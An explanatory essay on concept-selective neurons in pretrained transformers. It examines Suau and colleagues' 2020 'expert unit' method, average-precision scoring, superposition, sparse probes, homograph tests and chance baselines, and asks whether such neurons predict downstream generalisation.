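# Concept-selective neurons in pretrained transformers and what they say about generalisation

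## What is a concept-selective neuron, and why would it matter for generalisation?

A concept-selective neuron is a single element of a neural network whose activation is high when the input contains a particular concept and low when it does not. The input might be a sentence, and the concept might be "bird", or "chair" in the sense of a professor's post. Language models contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and any selectivity they have arises without being designed, as the model learns to predict words in very large collections of text. Researchers look for selectivity to understand how a model works internally, and because it might indicate how good the model is.

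Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, turned that last idea into a measurement. They took ten pretrained models and 1,641 concepts, each defined by a set of sentences that contain it and a set that do not. For every neuron, they measured how well its activation alone separates the two sets. They used average precision, which is 1 when the neuron's activation is higher for every sentence with the concept than for any sentence without it. They called neurons with high scores "expert units". They reported that models with experts for more of the concepts also did better on standard tests of language understanding.

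### Units in a transformer block

All ten models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of D numbers, its embedding. A stack of blocks then revises these lists. Each block has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions, so the numbers for "bank" can depend on a "river" three words earlier. The MLP works on each position separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) says that MLPs extract most of the features. Both parts add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which later blocks take as input.

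The learned weights in these parts are mostly in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, so each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs. In their 2020 study, Suau and colleagues treat each output number as a unit, or neuron. They examined four linear layers per block, labelled A, Aproj, B and Bproj. In the standard GPT-2 design, A turns D numbers into 3D, which attention uses to work out which positions to draw on and what to take from them. Aproj maps the result of attention back to D numbers. In the MLP, B expands D numbers to 4D, a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and Bproj compresses them back to D. The four layers together have 3D + D + 4D + D = 9D units per block.

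GPT2-L, the largest GPT-2 model in the study, has 36 blocks and an embedding width of 1,280, which gives 36 × 9 × 1,280 = 414,720 units. RoBERTa-L, which processes a whole sentence at once instead of left to right, has 24 blocks of width 1,024, so it has 221,184 units.

This is a wide definition of a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues, like many later researchers, count only the 4D values that come out of the nonlinear function in the MLP. They do so because that function acts on each value separately, so mixing the values together would change what the network computes. In the residual stream, however, one could in principle rotate the axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have the same model. So there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one unit of Aproj or Bproj, whose outputs go straight into the stream, and Suau and colleagues found very few concepts there.

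### Three things that go by the name of generalisation

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers that test generalisation in language processing and found no real agreement on what the word should cover. They describe it roughly as the ability to carry over representations, knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. Researchers differ on how new the experience has to be.

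The least demanding sense of generalisation is performance on unseen data from the training distribution. Researchers split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. A second sense is downstream performance, where they fine-tune a pretrained model (train it a little further on labelled examples of some task) and score it on that task. The third is transfer from one language or task to another, as when a model learns to answer questions from English examples and is then tested in Finnish. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which models that scored very well on random splits failed when the genre, domain or form of the task changed.

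In their 2020 claim, Suau and colleagues use "generalization power" to mean a model's average downstream performance on two collections of tests, GLUE and SQuAD. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE from nine English tasks on sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable, or whether one sentence follows from another. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a segment of the passage. A second version adds 53,775 questions that cannot be answered from the passage, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021).

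A high average on these tests is good evidence that pretraining gave the model a useful starting point. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the test examples for most tasks resemble the ones used in fine-tuning, though one GLUE task includes a test section from genres absent from its training data. It is almost no evidence of transfer between languages, because every task is in English. The average also covers ten GLUE datasets instead of nine, because Suau and colleagues include a small diagnostic set that comes with the benchmark. Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not expect scores on that set to reflect "overall performance or generalization in downstream applications".

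### Where the idea came from

The closest precursor to the 2020 study is *Network Dissection*, in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied convolutional networks, then the standard image models. They used images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with concepts such as lamp, wheel, grass and red. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared those regions with the labelled ones. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two regions, divided by the area of their union, exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. Still, when human raters looked at units they could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network, they accepted 71 percent of the method's labels.

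Bau and colleagues then counted how many different concepts had at least one detector, which is nearly what the 2020 study would count for text. They also plotted the number of object detectors in each network against its accuracy at recognising human actions in photographs, a task it had not been trained for. Accuracy rose with the number of detectors, a direct precedent for the claim about language models.

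The same paper also contains reasons for caution. The network with the best accuracy on actions had fewer object detectors than a network of the same architecture trained on scenes, and Bau and colleagues suspected that how well the concepts suit the task matters as well as how many there are. When they tripled the width of one layer, many more detectors appeared, but accuracy on the original task fell by half a percentage point. In their most telling experiment, they applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the network can still produce the same outputs. Yet the number of concepts with a detector dropped by 80 percent. A count of detectors therefore measures how well concepts line up with single units, not how much information the layer holds. Good performance does not require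 this alignment, so if the count tracks performance across models, the explanation must lie in what training tends to produce.

A famous example from language appeared the same year in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text step by step, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote reviews with the corresponding tone.

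The result drew attention because the network had been given no sentiment labels. But sentiment is probably among the most useful things to track when predicting the text of reviews, and the network's abilities did not extend far beyond reviews. It did poorly at judging how closely two sentences were related when they described images and videos. A network can therefore have one excellent unit and still be competent only in a fairly narrow area, so a claim about generalisation needs many expert units for diverse concepts. The 2020 paper does not mention the sentiment neuron, but *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) discusses it as earlier work on expert units.

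Besides the vision work, the 2020 paper cites neuroscience. It cites Hill and Schneider's *Brain Changes in the Development of Expertise* (2006), a review of how brain activity changes as people acquire skills, for the view of the brain as a network of specialised modules. It cites *Excitatory and Inhibitory Subnetworks Are Equally Selective during Decision-Making* (Najafi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) for the statement that neurons become more selective as humans learn, but that experiment used mice. The mice learned to lick a left or right spout to report whether a train of clicks and flashes was fast or slow. Najafi and colleagues scored single neurons as classifiers of the animal's coming choice, much as Suau and colleagues would score units, and found that the share of choice-selective neurons rose threefold over training.

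This is at best suggestive evidence for the hypothesis. The mice improved as their neurons became more selective, but that is a relation within each animal over time, whereas the 2020 claim compares different fully trained models. The mouse data also fit a less modular picture. Most individual neurons were only weakly selective, even in trained animals, and Najafi and colleagues could predict choices accurately only by combining many of them.

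### The opposite expectation

Many researchers would have predicted that counting expert units reveals little, because they expect a model's knowledge to lie in patterns across many units. On this view, most single units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), researchers can very rarely interpret a single neuron in a language model as sensitive to just one concept.

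The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is any property of the input that a person could recognise, which includes the tested concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom occur together and the network can tolerate the interference.

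An example shows how this would affect a count of experts. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, with the first along the horizontal axis, and the two units are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, the horizontal unit's activation is 1.00 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. This unit is polysemantic. Yet if the features have similar strengths and rarely occur together, inputs with the first feature always rank highest by activation, so the unit has perfect average precision for that feature. The vertical unit is an expert for the second feature in the same way. The other three features have no expert, although the network stores all five equally well.

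An expert unit for one concept may therefore also respond to others, and a model may represent a concept without having an expert unit for it. Superposition also does not always make neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct, and notes that superposition gave rise to both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the toy models.

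Real language models seem to use both dedicated neurons and combinations of neurons to represent features. Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven models of between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers they found mostly superposition, with features spread over small combinations of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers they found neurons that looked dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text is Python code, though they thought their methods could not yet support firm claims about monosemanticity (one neuron, one feature). They compare these possibilities to theories about the brain: local coding, where one cell responds to one very specific stimulus, such as pictures of Jennifer Aniston; sparse coding, where a small group of cells does; and population coding, where a whole region is involved.

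Opinion has recently shifted partly back towards studying single neurons. For several years the favoured remedy for polysemanticity was the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as these features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", raises a similar challenge to transcoders, a related kind of network that stands in for a whole MLP layer. The same paper acknowledges that learned features score as more interpretable than neurons on the standard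 evaluations. These findings make it reasonable to ask whether a count of selective neurons indicates anything about how well a model will perform, but they don't settle the question.

### The two claims

Suau and colleagues claim that the larger the share of concepts for which a model has at least one expert unit, the better its downstream performance. They report a squared correlation of 0.833, averaged over the tests, and propose counting these concepts as a way to rank models without fine-tuning them. Superposition could undermine this claim, because the count ignores any concept that a model represents only across several units.

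The overlap claim concerns the units that two concepts share. Suau and colleagues take the top 1 percent of units for each concept by average precision, about 2,200 units in RoBERTa-L, and count how many are on both lists. They find that concepts with related meanings share more units, and they take this as evidence that the model learned those concepts together. The claim is compatible with polysemantic units and in a sense depends on them, since a unit dedicated to one concept could not be on two lists. Overlap might also matter for generalisation in the sense of transfer, if what a model learns about one concept, language or task helps with another because the same units serve both.

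## How are neurons that classify a concept found?

To find expert units for each concept, Suau and colleagues score every unit on sentences that contain the concept (positives) and sentences that do not (negatives). This involves no training, so a unit can score well only if pretraining already made it selective. But the scores also depend on which sentences are used and on several choices that look like technical details.

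### The sentences

The sentences come from OneSec, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which one word per sentence is labelled with its meaning. The labels come from WordNet, a database of English that lists each sense of a word separately. For example, chair%1:06:00 is the seat, and chair%1:04:00 is the professor's post. The 1 after the percent sign stands for a noun. All the concepts are nouns, so the count excludes verbs, adjectives and grammatical patterns.

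A program assigned the labels. Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2019), in *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data*, assumed that a word keeps the same sense throughout a Wikipedia category, so that "chair" would always mean the seat in articles about furniture. This gave them hundreds of thousands of labelled sentences without manual labelling. They report that a model trained on these sentences to tell word senses apart did better than when trained on other data labelled automatically or semi-automatically. Some labels are still wrong, and Suau and colleagues list weak annotation among their study's limitations.

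They kept every sense with more than 100 sentences and built two kinds of concept. In the 1,344 sense concepts, the positive sentences contain a word in one particular sense, and the negatives are random sentences labelled for some other word. In the 297 homograph concepts, the negatives contain the same word in a different sense. For example, the positives might use "chair" to mean a professorship, and the negatives might use it to mean a piece of furniture. The positive and negative sets each have between 100 and 1,000 sentences, and a concept has about 1,500 sentences on average.

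The choice of negatives limits what a high score can mean. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a search for a "politician" neuron. If all the examples are names of people, some of them politicians, a neuron for anything political will score just as well. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general will too. The sense concepts use random negatives, so many such alternatives remain possible. OneSec also assigns labels by category, so the positives for one sense probably come from articles on similar subjects, and a unit could score well by responding to the subject.

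OneSec's sentences come from Wikipedia. In their 2022 paper, Suau and colleagues say they chose OneSec because the GPT-2 models had not trained on Wikipedia. BERT, another of the models in the 2020 comparison, did train on it, so some models had probably seen the test sentences before and others had not.

### From activations to a ranking

A unit produces one activation per token, but the search needs one number per sentence, so Suau and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens. If a unit responds strongly to "sparrow", a sentence containing that word gets a high value, however long it is. In the 2022 version, they ignore padding, the filler tokens added to make sentences equal in length.

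They then sort the sentences from the highest value to the lowest and check how far the positives have risen to the top. Two quantities describe this at any rank r. Precision, P(r), is the share of the first r sentences that are positive. Recall, R(r), is the share of all positives that are among the first r. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = Σ [R(r) − R(r − 1)] × P(r), summed over all ranks.

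Recall only rises when the next sentence is positive, and always by the same amount. So AP is simply the precision at each positive, averaged over the positives. Suppose a unit ranks three positives and three negatives like this:

| Rank | Sentence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | + | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | − | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | + | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 5 | − | 3/5 | 3/3 |
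| 6 | − | 3/6 | 3/3 |

The positives are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so AP = (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.917. Suau and colleagues repeat this for every unit and rank the units by AP.

Mistakes near the top of the ranking lower AP the most. Moving the one misplaced negative from rank 3 to rank 1 would reduce AP to 0.639. This matters for the main result of the 2020 study, which counts a concept only if some unit reaches an AP of 0.997 (for sense concepts) or 0.985 (for homographs), the thresholds that best matched downstream scores. A unit that ranks one negative above all the positives but makes no other mistakes would have an AP of 0.958 with 100 positives and 0.994 with 1,000, missing the 0.997 threshold in both cases.

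Some negative sentences probably contain the concept they are meant to exclude. The paper describes the negatives for sense concepts as lacking the keyword, but its selection method uses only the labelled word. A sentence labelled for "table" could easily mention a chair and still be used as a negative for "chair". Some concepts clearly have clean sets, because the best unit in GPT2-L reaches 1.0000 for them. But when a concept just misses the threshold, it is hard to know whether the model lacks a good unit or the data contain a bad sentence.

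### The base rate

If a unit's activation is unrelated to the concept, ranking the sentences by activation puts them in random order. The unit's average precision (AP) is then close to the base rate, the share of positives in the set. The base rate is about 0.09 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and 0.5 with 1,000 of each.

The base rate also affects useful units. A unit might activate more strongly on one negative in twenty than on any positive, but rank all other negatives below every positive. Its AP is 0.85 on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, but 0.45 on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, although the unit behaves the same way. A single AP threshold is therefore stricter for concepts with few positive sentences. In the 2020 study, this influences which concepts count as acquired, but it doesn't favour any model, because every model gets the same sentences. It also makes APs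 hard to compare across studies.

*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) uses the same search to compare concepts in language models with human judgements of similarity. It treats an AP of 0.5 as the line between units positively and negatively associated with a concept, but its main experiments use 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, so the line should be near 0.29. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), which applies AP to the features of sparse autoencoders, guards against this error more directly. It keeps only features that fire more often when the concept is present than when it is absent, then ranks them by AP.

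### Average precision or area under the ROC curve

The usual alternative to AP is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. In the six-sentence example, eight of the nine positive–negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.889. Chance level is 0.5 whatever the base rate, which makes scores easier to compare.

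However, AUROC can be high for a poor detector when positives are scarce. The unit that ranks one negative in twenty above the positives has an AUROC of 0.95 on both of the sets above. Yet on the set with 100 positives, its 50 strongest activations are all on negatives, so nobody reading those sentences would call it a detector. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, matches neurons to concepts by AUROC and reports that matches at lower thresholds did not reliably capture the specific activation patterns of interest.

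*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 measures of how well a concept fits a neuron by corrupting the concept's labels. Each test started with a neuron and a concept that fits it. One test removed half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other added about as many wrong labels as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both tests.

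They define most measures by how well the concept predicts the neuron's activation. The expert search instead predicts the concept from the activation, so the relevant results are for what they call inverse measures. When they removed labels, inverse AUROC fell noticeably for only 53 percent of neurons, while the inverse area under the precision-recall curve, which is AP, fell for 99 percent. When they added wrong labels, both fell for more than 95 percent.

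AP is therefore the safer of the two measures, but it isn't ideal. Oikarinen and colleagues rate its inverse version as borderline because in theory it fails when exactly half the inputs contain the concept. They also used neurons whose function they already knew to test how well each measure scores correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones. Inverse AP scored 0.69, inverse AUROC 0.76 and plain correlation 0.88. They trace most failures in the label tests to concepts that are rare in the data. No OneSec concept is very rare within its own set of sentences, so the choice of measure probably matters less there than it would in ordinary text.

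### Which token, and how many units

Taking the maximum over tokens suits a concept that one word can express. But a longer sentence gives a unit more chances to reach a high value, so if the positives for a concept were longer than the negatives, a unit could score higher from length alone. The maximum also hides units whose activation drops when the concept appears, because a low value on one token doesn't lower the maximum over the others. And it discards where the unit fired. Gurnee and colleagues warn that after any such pooling, a neuron for French nouns can look the same as a neuron for French.

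*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses the final token instead. The study looked for units selective for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, in Llama 3 and other models. Its sentences were the 60 items of a standard questionnaire, each describing one trait. Using the final token is sensible here because a trait is a property of the whole statement, and a left-to-right model can draw on every word only at the last position. But the model is also prompted to name the trait, so activations at that position may partly reflect the answer it is about to give, whereas a maximum would include activations from earlier in the text. Using the final token for a concept like "bird" would raise a different problem, because the model may no longer be representing birds by the end of the sentence.

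After scoring the units, researchers must decide which ones count as experts. If they use a fixed threshold, they may find none and can then say that the model lacks an expert for the concept. A top-k rule always returns k units, even if none of them is good. The two rules can give very different results for the same model. In RoBERTa-L, the median sense concept has only 7 units with an AP of at least 0.95, so nearly all of the roughly 2,200 units in the top 1 percent, which Suau and colleagues use to measure overlap, fall below that level.

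Harada and Hamada use only top-ranked sets, and they vary the size with the purpose. They take 1,000 units per trait to see which layers the units are in, 10 percent to measure overlap between traits, and 30 percent to intervene on the model. At 30 percent, "concept-selective" is a very loose description. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, follow the 2022 version of the method with 200 OneSec concepts and machine translations of their sentences. They compare the top 500 units across languages, but they also correlate the AP scores of all the MLP neurons, which needs no cut-off.

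### Luck and stability

In a model with hundreds of thousands of units, some will separate any two sets of sentences fairly well by chance. Suau and colleagues choose units and report their average precision on the same sentences, so chance inflates the reported scores. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to choose units and to score them.

A rough calculation shows when luck could explain a high score. It uses AUROC because the standard deviation of AUROC under random ordering has a simple formula. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.03. If all 414,720 units in GPT2-L ranked the sentences randomly and independently, the highest AUROC would be about 0.64. An AP of 0.95 requires a much higher AUROC than that, so luck cannot explain the experts in the 2020 study, though it might push a good unit over a threshold like 0.997. The questionnaire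 has only 12 items for a trait and 48 for the others, which raises the standard deviation to 0.09. Under the same assumptions, the highest AUROC among the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B would be about 0.9, so a high score for a single unit on 60 sentences is weak evidence.

Another way to check whether units were selected by chance is to draw new sentences and see whether the same units rank highest. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple did this with GPT-2 before their main experiments. They took the concepts in 50 word pairs and had three language models write 7,000 sentences for each concept, half stories and half factual descriptions. For each concept, they drew between 100 and 500 of its sentences as positives and either 1,000 or 2,000 sentences for other concepts as negatives. They repeated each draw eight times, found the expert units each time at AP thresholds between 0.5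 and 0.9, and compared the eight sets of units.

Agreement between the sets, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either), was about 0.8. If the two sets are the same size, about eight of every nine units in each are also in the other. Agreement rose with more positive examples, but only slightly beyond 300. The choice of language model for writing the sentences made little difference, although GPT-4 wrote more varied ones.

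Using 2,000 negatives instead of 1,000 lowered agreement at the higher thresholds. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include sentences related to the concept, such as a sentence about cats that also mentions dogs, or that it activates more polysemantic neurons. The lower base rate of positives could also explain the drop. Doubling the negatives lowers the AP of almost every imperfect unit, so fewer units reach a threshold of 0.9, and this smaller set may change more from draw to draw.

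This is good evidence that the search finds real properties of a model rather than accidents of sampling. It doesn't show that the units respond to the intended concept, because new samples from the same pool share any other features its examples have in common. It also doesn't cover the thresholds of 0.985 and 0.997, where the count of acquired concepts depends on the single best unit rather than a set of units.

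### What it costs

Running the model takes most of the computation. The 2020 dataset has about 2.5 million sentences, counting repeats across concepts. Suau and colleagues estimate 9 milliseconds per sentence for BERT-B, a model with 110 million parameters, which gives 6.15 hours on one graphics processor or about 45 minutes on eight. Storing an AP for every unit and concept in GPT2-L takes about 2.5 gigabytes. They argue that this method takes less computation than testing a model on GLUE and SQuAD. One SQuAD evaluation of BERT-B takes 24 minutes, but researchers need several to find good fine-tuning settings and to tell differences from noise.

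The estimate excludes the time to compute AP. In the 2022 paper, Suau and colleagues put that at 13 seconds per concept for GPT-2, which would add almost six hours for all 1,641 concepts if one processor handled them one at a time. For a single concept, the whole search takes about 37 seconds with a graphics processor and 113 seconds without one.

### Probes that combine units

Ranking units one at a time can only find concepts that single units separate. The main alternative is the k-sparse probe, developed by Gurnee and colleagues. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether a feature is present. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons and compares a weighted sum of their activations with a cut-off. With k = 1 it is close to the expert search, except that the weight can be negative, so it also finds neurons whose activation falls when the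 concept appears.

Choosing the k neurons is difficult because there are so many possible sets. Suau and colleagues calculate that there are about 10^136 ways to pick 30 units from GPT2-L. Gurnee and colleagues work on one layer at a time and first discard most neurons, keeping those whose average activation differs most between positives and negatives. For small k, they then use an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the remaining neurons. For larger k, they train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain on these, and repeat until k are left. Finally, they fit the weights for the chosen neurons and test the probe on held-out data. They report precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1 score.

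Separate precision and recall scores help with interpretation because they distinguish two patterns that a single average precision (AP) score would not. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the feature, or to unrelated things as well. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower. For example, one neuron found in a search for verb neurons had high precision and low recall, and it turned out to respond to most verbs but not to passive ones.

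The benefit of combining neurons is clearest with superposition. In the earlier example of five features stored in two units, three features had no expert. A 2-sparse probe can recover all of them. The probe for the third feature, whose direction is at 144 degrees, multiplies the horizontal unit by −0.81 and the vertical unit by 0.59, then adds the results. The total is 1.00 when that feature is present, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so inputs with the third feature always score highest.

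Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons separated the cases almost perfectly in that narrow comparison, and an expert search with the same sentences would have given them high scores. On a much larger collection of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than for "social security". However, the summed activations of three of these neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. The sum worked because each neuron responded to a different set of unrelated phrases, and only "social security" activated all three.

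However, a good k-sparse probe is not proof of superposition. The model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. Each neuron would have a clear meaning but classify the concept poorly alone, while the three together would classify it well. Probes can also miss neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe may use only one of them, whereas a ranking by AP lists both.

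Some later work determines the number of neurons from the data. *H-Neurons* (2025) trains a linear classifier on the contributions of all neurons to predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It sets the strength of the penalty based on the sum of the classifier's accuracy on unseen answers and the model's score on trivia questions when the selected neurons are suppressed. The trivia score makes the selection depend partly on how the neurons affect the model's output, which neither AP nor an ordinary probe takes into account.

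## Do these neurons detect a meaning or only a word?

For most concepts in the 2020 study, a unit can get a near-perfect score just by responding to a word. Every positive sentence for "chair" in the sense of a seat contains "chair" or "chairs". Few of the negatives do, so a unit that fires on the word in any sense, including a professorship, ranks nearly all the positives first. Its average precision (AP) would be about the same as that of a unit that responds to seats.

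The homograph concepts remove this shortcut because the word appears in every sentence, positive and negative. A neuron that detects only the word then ranks the sentences more or less at random, and its AP falls to the base rate.

### The same word on both sides

Suau and colleagues found far fewer experts for homographs, even though they set a lower threshold for them (0.985 instead of 0.997).

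| Model | Sense concepts acquired, of 1,344 | Homographs acquired, of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Lm | 240 | 12 |
| GPT2-L | 202 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-L | 197 | 15 |
| XLM | 125 | 16 |
| BERT-L | 101 | 17 |
| DistilBERT | 49 | 17 |
| GPT2-M | 49 | 9 |
| GPT2-S | 24 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-B | 23 | 11 |
| BERT-B | 14 | 17 |

RoBERTa-Lm, which is RoBERTa-L further trained on a GLUE task, acquires 17.86 percent of the sense concepts. No model acquires more than 5.72 percent of the homographs.

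The thresholds do not create this gap. In GPT2-L, the best unit has an AP above 0.90 for 1,316 of the 1,344 sense concepts, but for only 56 of the 297 homographs. The best unit for Connecticut the river scores 1.0000 against random sentences and the best unit for Connecticut the state scores 0.9998, but the best unit for telling river from state scores only 0.7227. Two senses of "inspiration" also score 1.0000 and 0.9998 against random sentences, but only 0.4088 against each other. Unless the labels are badly wrong, none of the units with a perfect score for the river can be a river detector, because a river detector would also separate the river from the state.

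Some of the labels are probably wrong, though. Scarlini and colleagues chose a sense for each word in a Wikipedia category by comparing the words around it with words typical of each sense. This should work well for "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race, but it is much less convincing for "market", where one sense is the world of buying and selling and the other is the customers for a product. The best AP for that pair in RoBERTa-L is 0.523, and it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the model rather than the labels. Even a unit that detects a sense perfectly can miss the threshold because of a few wrong labels. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, for example, its AP drops to about 0.98 if 2 percent of the negatives really contain the positive sense.

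The base rate also makes single homograph scores hard to interpret. OneSec has fewer sentences for less common senses. With the settings that Scarlini and colleagues used for English, a word's second sense gets about a quarter as many sentences as its first, so the base rate would be near 0.19 if the second sense supplies the positives. The score of 0.523 for "market" could therefore be close to chance or well above it, depending on how many sentences each sense has. But base rates can't explain the gap between the two kinds of concept. A sense concept has plenty of random negatives, so its positives are usually tested against at least as many negatives as they would be in a homograph test.

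Models with many sense experts are no better at separating homographs, although they should be if those experts represented meanings. Across the ten models, the correlation between the number of sense concepts and the number of homographs separated is only 0.10, and BERT-B has the fewest sense concepts but ties for the most homographs. The three GPT-2 models have the three lowest homograph counts. They are also the only models in the group that process text strictly from left to right, so at the word "chair" they cannot yet use the words that come after it. Their low counts are what one would expect if separating homographs takes context, although counts between 4 and 17 are too small to be strong evidence.

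Even a neuron that distinguishes the senses of a homograph may not represent those senses, because the article's topic can also indicate which sense is meant. Sentences about mechanical springs tend to mention things like force and gravity, so a neuron that responds to physics vocabulary could separate them from sentences about the season without responding to the word "spring" at all.

### What luck can produce

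Luck matters more for homographs, because many of their best scores are low. With 100 positives and 100 negatives in random order, the standard deviation of AUROC is √(201 / (12 × 100 × 100)) = 0.041. If the 221,184 units in RoBERTa-L were independent, the highest AUROC expected by chance would be about four and a half standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.68. The AP of that unit would be similar, because half the sentences are positives. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, the highest AUROC expected by chance would be only about 0.56. Real units are correlated, so there are effectively fewer independent units, which lowers both figures.

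Random ordering therefore can't explain the sense experts or the homographs with scores above 0.9, but it could explain some of the weaker homographs. About a third of the homographs in GPT2-L have a best AP of 0.68 or less, and for those with few sentences, the "best expert" may not be an expert.

However, this calculation assumes that a unit's responses to different sentences are independent, which is unrealistic even for a network with random weights. Such a network gives the same token the same embedding each time, so a unit that responds strongly to "elevator" in one sentence will tend to do so in others. Suppose the negatives contain 5,000 different tokens and a unit's activation depends only on the token. Then each unit has a 1 in 5,000 chance of responding more strongly to "elevator" than to any of them. The A and B layers of RoBERTa-L's first block have 7,168 units between them,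 so one or two would detect "elevator" perfectly by chance, with an AP of 1.

The estimate is an upper limit, because real text is harder for a random unit to classify. "Elevator" and "elevators" are usually different tokens, and a random unit is very unlikely to rank both above all others. Attention also mixes in information from neighbouring words, and some negative examples contain the keyword. A trained unit with an AP of 0.997 for a word with a common plural has therefore probably learned to treat the two forms alike. This is more than matching a token, but still well short of detecting a meaning.

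### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is a better control than shuffled sentences because it keeps the words consistent and removes only the learning. The most direct test would be to count acquired concepts in untrained copies of the ten models, but Suau and colleagues examined only trained ones.

Riemenschneider and Frank come closest to answering this question. They studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model whose developers released versions saved during training, and recorded which layers held the top 500 MLP neurons for each concept. In the untrained model, the first layer held the largest share, which they attribute to word overlap, the only cue an untrained model has. The first layer's share was even larger after 1,000 training steps.

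By step 100,000, the early layers still had a concentration of top neurons, but the share fell to a low at layer 10 and then rose to two peaks in later layers. Neurons also came to be shared between languages in the middle layers. So training seems to create a kind of concept-selective neuron that the untrained model lacks, and to create them in different layers. But a top-500 list shows where the best neurons are without measuring how good they are, so we can't use it to work out how many concepts an untrained BLOOM would "acquire" at 0.95 or 0.997.

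An untrained network can easily look as if it has learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to pick out the tokens that activate the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions did about equally well for trained and random networks, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

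Heap and colleagues' most useful comparison here is a trained model in which every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, which dropped the scores to near chance. Features can apparently look interpretable without training, but only if each token keeps the same embedding. Trained and random networks did differ in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer.

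These are autoencoder features, not neurons, so the result applies to neurons only by analogy. Still, the same measurement would be easy to make on expert units. If nearly all of a "chair" unit's activation falls on "chair" and "chairs", it is a word detector. If much of it falls on "sofa", "seat" and "stool", the unit responds to more than the word.

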